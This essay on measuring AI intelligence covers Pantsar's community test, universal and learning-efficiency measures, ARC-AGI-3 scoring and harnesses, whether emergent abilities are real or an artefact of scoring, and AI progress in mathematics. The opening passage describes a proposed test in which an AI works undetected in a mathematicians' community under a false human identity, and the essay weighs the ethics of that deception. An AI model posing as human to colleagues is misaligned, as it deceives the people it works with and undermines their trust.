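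Pantsar proposes a "community-based intelligence test". Researchers introduce an AI system into an online community without telling the members, let it take part in the community's normal work, and then find out whether anyone recognised it as a machine. Among mathematicians, for example, it might write papers and discuss them for a couple of years. If nobody detected it in that time, it would pass, and he would credit it with mathematical intelligence but not necessarily with general intelligence.

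This would replace five minutes of small talk with years of useful work. The system would still deceive its colleagues, since it would need a human-sounding name and perhaps a university affiliation. Pantsar considers this acceptable as long as the developers built the system to do mathematics, not to seem human. But to pass, it must still be taken for a human. He argues that it could outperform its human colleagues, yet a system that produced an important proof every day would soon arouse suspicion. The test would then miss the same kind of ability that the ordinary Turing test misses.

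Nobody has tried the proposal, and Pantsar says researchers would first have to deal with the ethics of giving a machine a false identity and the harm it might do to the community. He also concedes that communities may accept an unintelligent system through carelessness, or reject an intelligent one as soon as they learn it is a machine. He expects careless acceptance to be limited, because communities have an interest in weeding out incompetent members.

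His own historical examples give reason for doubt. Herbert Simon, who helped create a 1956 theorem-proving program, wrote that it could think and had solved the mind-body problem, but few experts would now call such programs intelligent. In the same period, researchers often failed to recognise intelligence in animals. Long experience does not necessarily correct such errors, because members of a community learn from one another what to take seriously. If a few respected mathematicians praised or dismissed a newcomer's work, many others might follow them, and their agreement could add little evidence.

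## Can intelligence be measured by how efficiently a system learns?

A test of learning efficiency gives a system an unfamiliar problem and measures how much experience the system needs to solve it. The system doesn't have to seem human, and memorised answers should be of little use. The best-known test of this kind, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. But scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its memory and a way to act. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra scored only 70.3% with a different harness.

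### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a market. Their measure is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every *μ* in *E*

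- *π* is the agent, the system whose intelligence we want to know, and Υ(*π*) is its score.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate.
- *μ* is one of these environments.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

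Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about 1 in a million. This keeps the total finite and favours agents that try simple explanations first. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what happens. A program that can only play chess would score close to zero, because very few environments involve chess.

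Nobody can calculate the score, because the list of environments is infinite and because confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. Researchers can instead test an agent in a sample of simple environments, but the sample depends on the programming language they use to measure length. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of language make a poor agent score well or a powerful one score badly.

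The formula also doesn't account for where an agent's success comes from. If developers built in solutions to the simplest environments, the agent's score would rise just as much as if it had worked them out itself.

### Skill compared with what it cost to learn

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to fix this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of it with built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. In simplified form, it is the average over a range of tasks of:

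(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" means how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 10,000. The first is far more intelligent by this definition. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, compared chess masters only by the skill they reached, not by the time they took to reach it.

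A language model's pre-training counts as prior knowledge if measurement starts after it, and as experience if measurement starts before it. Either way, it goes in the denominator and lowers the score. Chollet's full formula measures all these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

Learning efficiency should reveal more about emergent intelligence than conversation does, because a system with compact general concepts should need only a few examples of something new. But a system can also learn a task quickly because it has practised thousands like it, and this has made earlier versions of Chollet's test hard to interpret.

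### The first two versions

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2020, the winning program in a public contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations.

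Language models initially did worse. They took four years to go from 0% to 5%, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. OpenAI's o3, one of a new type of model that reasons at length before answering, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

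The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that practice explains part of this progress. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its launch paper for the third version, describes how a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles would be truly new to the model. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's number code for colours, although nobody had given it the code. This shows that the model had seen puzzles in this format, but not how much that helped.

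### A game with no instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The model's instructions state that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. The model has to try an action, see what changes, guess the rules and the goal, and then plan. The game tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

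The designers allowed only ideas they consider basic to human thinking, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test applies Legg and Hutter's idea of complexity without having to find the shortest possible program.

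Of the 135 games, 25 are public. These are easier and serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private, and the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet. It keeps the last 55 for its contest. The hidden games are meant to differ from the public ones, so that practice on the public set helps less than it did with the grid puzzles.

### How the scoring works

The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play in a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the median player as the human baseline, which is the third-place player if four or five people finished.

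ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level as:

(human baseline actions ÷ machine's actions)²

If the human baseline is ten actions, a model that takes 20 earns (10/20)², or a quarter of the credit, and one that takes 100 would earn (10/100)², or 1%. In official runs, the foundation stops a model at five times the human baseline, which is 50 actions here, so the lowest score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%.

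Later levels count for more, so the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a machine matches the human baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and five times as many on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.04 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15, or about 26%, although it completed four of the five levels.

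The foundation changed two rules in April 2026, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. It changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, because the original baseline made luck too important. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beat the baseline on most levels could make up for one poor level. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, so they do not explain the later rise.

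The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. For the public set, ARC Prize lists 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

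On a discussion forum, the user momom2 likened the headline comparison of 100% for humans and below 1% for AI to "p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get a striking result. They also said the score was close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a machine matches the best humans. That overstates the problem now that the baseline is the median player among those who finish, and a machine can take 40% more actions than that player and still earn half the credit. But this baseline excludes players who gave up, so it describes people who are good at these games.

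### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that the record was still only 1.5% at the end of June. GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes as nearly four times the previous record.

In September, the foundation began reporting results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

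| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The later standard scores come from Faisal's account of the ARC Prize results of 4 December. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harness. The figures there for the other three recent models match their adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

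Many reports of Astra's success compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models were tested with different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. That is still a large improvement, and the harness cannot explain it.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation found that the leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually succeeded.

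The foundation's contest differs in that entries must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%. It had led at the halfway point with a small open model that, according to ARC Prize, played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* states that the $700,000 grand prize requires a score of 100%, and nobody has claimed it.

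### What two settings changed

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The company's researchers examined the games and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

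OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and "compaction" summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting gave it a hint about any game, so the official test result had understated what the model could already do.

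Astra's results with different amounts of reasoning show the same effect:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Reasoning effort made little difference once the model could keep its earlier work. The adapter also cost less at every reasoning level.

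Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard column with no extra reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off works things out in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that work in private and then lose it. If so, the standard score depends partly on where a model writes its reasoning.

### Harnesses that do more of the work

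Some harnesses add much more than memory. In one experiment from the launch paper, researchers built a harness around three public games, and the foundation then tried it on others. In a variant of the game tr87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. This shows that the model could read the grids and send its moves correctly, so its original failure had another cause. In bp35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness, which shows that a harness that greatly improves a model's score in one game may not help in another.

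ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores from 5.2% to 100% on the public games. An agent called baseline1, which scored 99.0%, writes a Python program that simulates the game, checks the program against what has happened, and plans its moves inside the simulation. Another agent, Retrodict, which scored 99.9%, lets the model act on a proposed rule only after the rule can account for the moves already recorded.

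Good scientists work in much the same way, but these methods also exploit the scoring. Only moves in the real game count as actions, so a system can try thousands of moves in its own simulation without adding to its action count. Human testers had no code to run and no notepad.

PRO-LONG, a harness that stores the game's history in an external log, scored about as well on ARC-AGI-3 as two specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler. According to Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, PRO-LONG needed 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens (the word fragments that companies charge for). Systems can therefore reach similar scores with very different amounts of computing.

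The foundation released a harness that completes every public game by replaying human solutions, so its 100% score reflects only human intelligence. For this reason, the foundation does not treat public scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence. The hidden games rule out simple replay, but their scores do not distinguish a model's ability from good general strategies built into its harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes a contest entry's leaderboard score of 75.56% to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any one component.

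### Which harness is fairer?

The foundation gives three main reasons for its standard harness. It wants to compare all models under the same conditions, and to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the engineers who prepared it for the games. It also believes that a machine with general intelligence should cope without special help, as the foundation's untrained human testers did. A model that can decide for itself what to write down should manage with notes alone. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, which shows that this is possible.

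However, the same harness affects models differently. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, so a harness that deletes it puts them at a disadvantage they would not face in ordinary use. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation had also used an older interface that lacked some newer features. The technology company Noqta argues that no harness is neutral, because every decision about what a model remembers favours some models over others.

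The comparison with people supports OpenAI on this point. Human testers received no more information about the games than the models did, but they did not forget their plans every time they pressed a key. A person who did would probably play very badly, but nobody would conclude that the person was unable to learn. The adapter therefore seems the better test of whether a model can learn a new game at all. Using it is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance. The standard harness is a better test of whether a model can record what it needs in a restricted space, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than intelligence.

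ARC Prize now reports the two results separately because they measure different things. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model, so the most informative comparisons change only the model or only the harness.

### What counting actions leaves out

Chollet's definition divides skill by prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a system gains during the game, which is far less than it gets in training. The designers tried to make that training irrelevant by using unfamiliar games and very basic concepts, but they cannot check whether developers trained a model on thousands of similar games. Astra's score shows that it learned these games in fewer moves than people did, but not that it learns more efficiently overall, because nobody has measured its training and a human childhood on the same scale.

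The score also doesn't account for computing power. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. Human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Most of that paid for their time, and the foundation estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost alongside performance, but a high cost doesn't lower a model's score.

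Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claims about what AI models lack. *ARC Prize 2025* had concluded that models' reasoning was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning they reasoned well only about subjects their training had covered. A few months later, models were working out the rules of hidden games that designers had built to avoid relying on acquired knowledge. Defenders of the earlier conclusion would now have to show that the models' training had covered something very similar to these games.

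Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In one game, a single line held the level, the rotation of a mechanism and the lengths of its parts. This resembles the coarse-graining in Krakauer and colleagues' definition, because it keeps what matters for prediction and drops the rest of the 4,096 cells. But the notes describe one game at a time, so they do not establish that Astra uses the same concepts across many kinds of problem. They also do not establish that what it writes down matches what happens inside the network.

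The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are short, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the best models when they use the adapter, since several score between 97% and 100%. The foundation plans to release the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with a focus on inventing new ideas.

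ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what AI models can do, but the scoring can make steady progress look abrupt. If a model went from using four times as many actions as a person to twice as many, and then to the same number, its score for a level would rise from 6% to 25% to 100%. The scoring probably explains only a small part of the jump, because the leading models tend either to fail a level or to complete it about as efficiently as a person. The main change was that they understood more games.

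## Do AI capabilities really appear suddenly?

Some capabilities do appear suddenly, but several of the most famous jumps are due in large part to how researchers scored the tests. The underlying skill jumps if a model quickly acquires its first working method for a task. The score can jump even while the skill improves steadily, if the test gives no credit for near misses. Usefulness jumps when a model that was almost good enough for a job becomes good enough. This happened in mathematics in 2026, when AI results helped settle 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months.

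### Three-digit addition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, popularised the use of "emergent" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. As scale increases, performance stays near chance over a long range and then rises well above it. They concluded that extending the trend from smaller models is not enough to predict these abilities.

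*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known example. As OpenAI's GPT-3 increased in size, its accuracy on three-digit addition rose from less than 1% to 8% and then 80%. GPT-3 came in no size between the 13-billion-parameter version that scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version that scored 80%, so the results don't show how suddenly accuracy rose across that thirteenfold gap.

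Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. In one, the task was to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected a flaw in its basic design. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters. Some techniques for using a model also helped only above a certain size. Telling a model to work step by step, for example, did not improve results below about 100 billion parameters.

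The model size at which an ability appears varies. Arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could allow an ability to appear in a smaller model.

These jumps seemed odd because models' overall performance improves smoothly with scale. It is usually measured by loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change abruptly without noticeably affecting the average loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting performance on one task with predicting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season.

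### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in AI capabilities come mainly from the researcher's choice of score. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Suppose an answer has five symbols and the test counts it as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its score is *p*⁵.

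| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the first two rows, the test score rises about tenfold, although the model has only gone from 2.5 mistakes per answer to one. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. For an answer with *L* symbols and a model with *N* parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write:

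accuracy ≈ [exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*)]^*L*

The part in square brackets is the chance of getting one symbol right. The constants *c* and *α* depend on the model family. Because *α* is negative, this chance rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. Raising it to the power *L* turns the smooth rise into a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that real mistakes are not independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

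Running the calculation backwards makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less dramatic. If every answer had four digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. These figures are rough, because some answers have three digits and GPT-3 reads numbers in chunks.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. With exact accuracy as the score, performance on the longer answers jumped. The jump became a smooth improvement when the researchers rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of symbols that would have to change to make an answer correct. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) explains that the strict score counts an answer with one wrong digit as badly as one that is off by a billion.

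Schaeffer and colleagues also found that small tests can hide weak abilities. A model that can do 0.3% of a certain kind of sum will get none right in about three out of four 100-question tests, so it will usually appear to lack the ability. When the researchers generated more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. This evidence is harder to dispute than the edit-distance result because it uses the original strict score.

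Most of the claimed jumps came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two of its 39 main scoring rules accounted for over 92% of them. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the model's most probable option is correct and none otherwise. Under the second rule, a model choosing between two options goes from no marks to full marks when its confidence in the correct one rises from 49% to 51%. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and the model's confidence in the correct option, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to LaMDA's answers, the jumps disappeared.

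The 92% figure would be more informative if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use these two scoring rules. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them, whatever causes the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways.

Finally, the researchers produced sudden jumps in ability on purpose. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, a skill in which nobody had reported any sudden change. The errors shrank gradually as the networks got larger. But when the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if the error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain network size.

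### What partial credit measures

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They warned that exact-match scoring could make many small improvements look like one sudden jump, and showed that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

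The two-option example above shows how the score on a single question can jump, but it does not fully explain a jump on a whole benchmark, which averages the results of many questions. If models crossed the 50% line on different questions at different model sizes, the average would rise gradually as models grew. The average rises sharply only if models cross that line on many questions at about the same size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

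Partial credit can also hide a real change in method. A model could get the last digit of a long sum right by memorising the sums of single digits, and could often get the first digit right by estimating. It would earn considerable partial credit without knowing how to carry. If it then learned to carry, its method would change suddenly, but edit distance might show only another modest gain.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden under a yes-or-no score but gradual under a finer one. The answer depends on why someone is asking. A shop that uses a model to add up bills should look at the yes-or-no score, since a bill with one wrong digit is still wrong. A developer who wants early warning of a new ability should look at the finer score. Neither score directly shows whether the model has a general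 method of addition.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps remain even without the strict score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at intervals during training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

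On eight of the benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved steadily from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar Chinese test; and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token, or word fragment, a probability of about 11%, since e^(−2.2) ≈ 0.11.

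Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability the models assigned to the correct option began to rise at the same loss as their accuracy, but the Brier score had already been improving before that point. They argue that a better Brier score does not always mean better knowledge.

A model's Brier score can improve even if the model gets no better at identifying the right answer. Suppose a question has four options, and the score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities assigned to all four, so that lower is better. A model that puts 70% on an option at random and 10% on each of the others will average 1.02. If it instead puts 25% on each, it will score 0.75. The score improves only because the model has become less confident in its guesses. Some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could have been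 of this kind.

Du and colleagues found that scores on the four hard benchmarks stayed flat until loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. Forecasts based on the flat scores would still be misleading. The link to loss also explains why the size at which an ability appears can vary so much, because a smaller model that trains on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one. LLaMA-13B, for example, did better on MMLU than GPT-3, which had 13 times as many parameters. The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer used in this experiment, so other developers cannot use it as a general threshold.

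*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

### Identical training, different results

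Two networks of the same size can learn different things from the same data because their parameters start out random. Training a large model is too expensive to repeat many times, so most graphs of performance against scale show a single model of each size. A jump on such a graph could come from the increase in size or from luck.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the role of luck by training small networks hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks adding well and others failing. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure based on the worst error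 in each answer.

As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. For example, suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of networks succeed at four increasing sizes, with successful networks scoring 90% and the others zero. The average score rises steadily from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. A researcher who trains one network of each size will see only scores of zero or 90%, and will probably report a jump. The jump between those networks is real, but it could appear at a different size with another set of random starts.

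Still, no network below a certain size succeeded. Above that size, a few networks succeeded, but most did so only when they were much larger. The minimum size for learning an ability can therefore be much smaller than the size at which a single training run is likely to produce it.

Zhao and colleagues tested language models without training them from scratch. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, replaced part of its upper layers with random numbers, and trained it further on news articles and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture of the two. When MMLU made up 5% of the training data, most of the models scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two clusters, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large succeeded reliably with 10%. The clusters also appeared in the models' loss, so strict scoring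 did not create them.

But the failing models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers. Much of the split therefore reflected whether models could answer in the right format, rather than how well they knew the subjects. The language-model experiment is thus weaker evidence of sudden intelligence than the addition experiment, in which the successful networks had learned a method that worked beyond the lengths they had practised.

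*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for sudden jumps in capability within single training runs. It studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. In one task, a model read a sequence, then most of it again, and had to supply the next item.

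Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied with the random start. The probability a model gave the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of the 143,000-step training run, the copies were 1,000 steps apart, so the jump took less than 1% of training. The jump coincided with a change in which earlier words the model attended to. Baherwani and colleagues mostly used one prompt per task because the timing differed slightly between prompts, but they report that the findings also hold for larger sets of prompts.

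If a model learns thousands of small skills suddenly, but at different times, its overall loss could still fall smoothly. That would reconcile sudden learning with the regular improvement that Ganguli and colleagues described. A sudden change in loss also does not necessarily mean that everything inside the model changed suddenly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a network whose error and loss fell abruptly, although the relevant parameters had been moving towards the solution for some time.

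### One ability or many?

GPT-3's prompts for addition included a few solved examples. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters, is called in-context learning. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) argues from more than 1,000 experiments that many supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, and are not separate abilities.

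This is mainly an objection to the claim that models acquire many new abilities that nobody trained them for. It does not show that scores rise smoothly. If the general ability to learn a task from examples, called in-context learning, improves, scores on many tasks could suddenly rise together. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which in-context learning appeared within a short period of training.

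Calling an ability "just" in-context learning can also understate its significance. A system that can work out many unfamiliar tasks from a few examples has more of the breadth that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergent intelligence than one with dozens of unrelated skills. Models that learn the rules of a new game in ARC-AGI-3 are also learning in context, though from their own moves instead of solved examples. Test scores alone cannot show whether they do so with compact general concepts.

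*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends that before calling an ability emergent, researchers use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove solved examples from them, and look inside the model for signs of progress before the visible jump. Few of the famous cases pass all of these checks. In Du and colleagues' study, the late start on MMLU still appears with a continuous score, but the prompts contained solved examples, so the models may have been getting better at using the examples as well as at answering the questions.

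### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, the jump in usefulness is much easier to see than any jump in skill. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the six months before the post, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

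AI's progress in mathematics came in several steps. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but notes that success on puzzles with known answers did not necessarily mean success in research. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten research problems. Between them, four systems earned passing grades on seven of the ten, according to Carolyn Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* in the Washington Post.

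In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had produced new results on ten open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000 in total. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 more problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

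*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the 372 in the October release were about 9% of them. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000.

The model also did not rely on one easy kind of result. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case that a search might find. djbinder found a similar share of counterexamples among AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, slightly below the share among human results over the past decade.

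Many mathematicians had not expected this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens describes one of the October results as something he had thought "complete science fiction". It concerned the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of these zeros lie on one line. The October proof confined them to a narrower band around that line, which nobody had managed before. So even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only a few weeks after a major partial result, although the two came from different companies' models.

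### Why usefulness can jump when skill does not

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that strict scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. The same arithmetic helps explain sudden gains in mathematics, where strict scoring is necessary because a proof with a false step that nobody can repair is not a proof. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model's mistakes are independent. If each step is right 95% of the time, the whole proof will be right 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A steady fall in the error rate could therefore take a system from nearly useless to reliable within a few generations of models.

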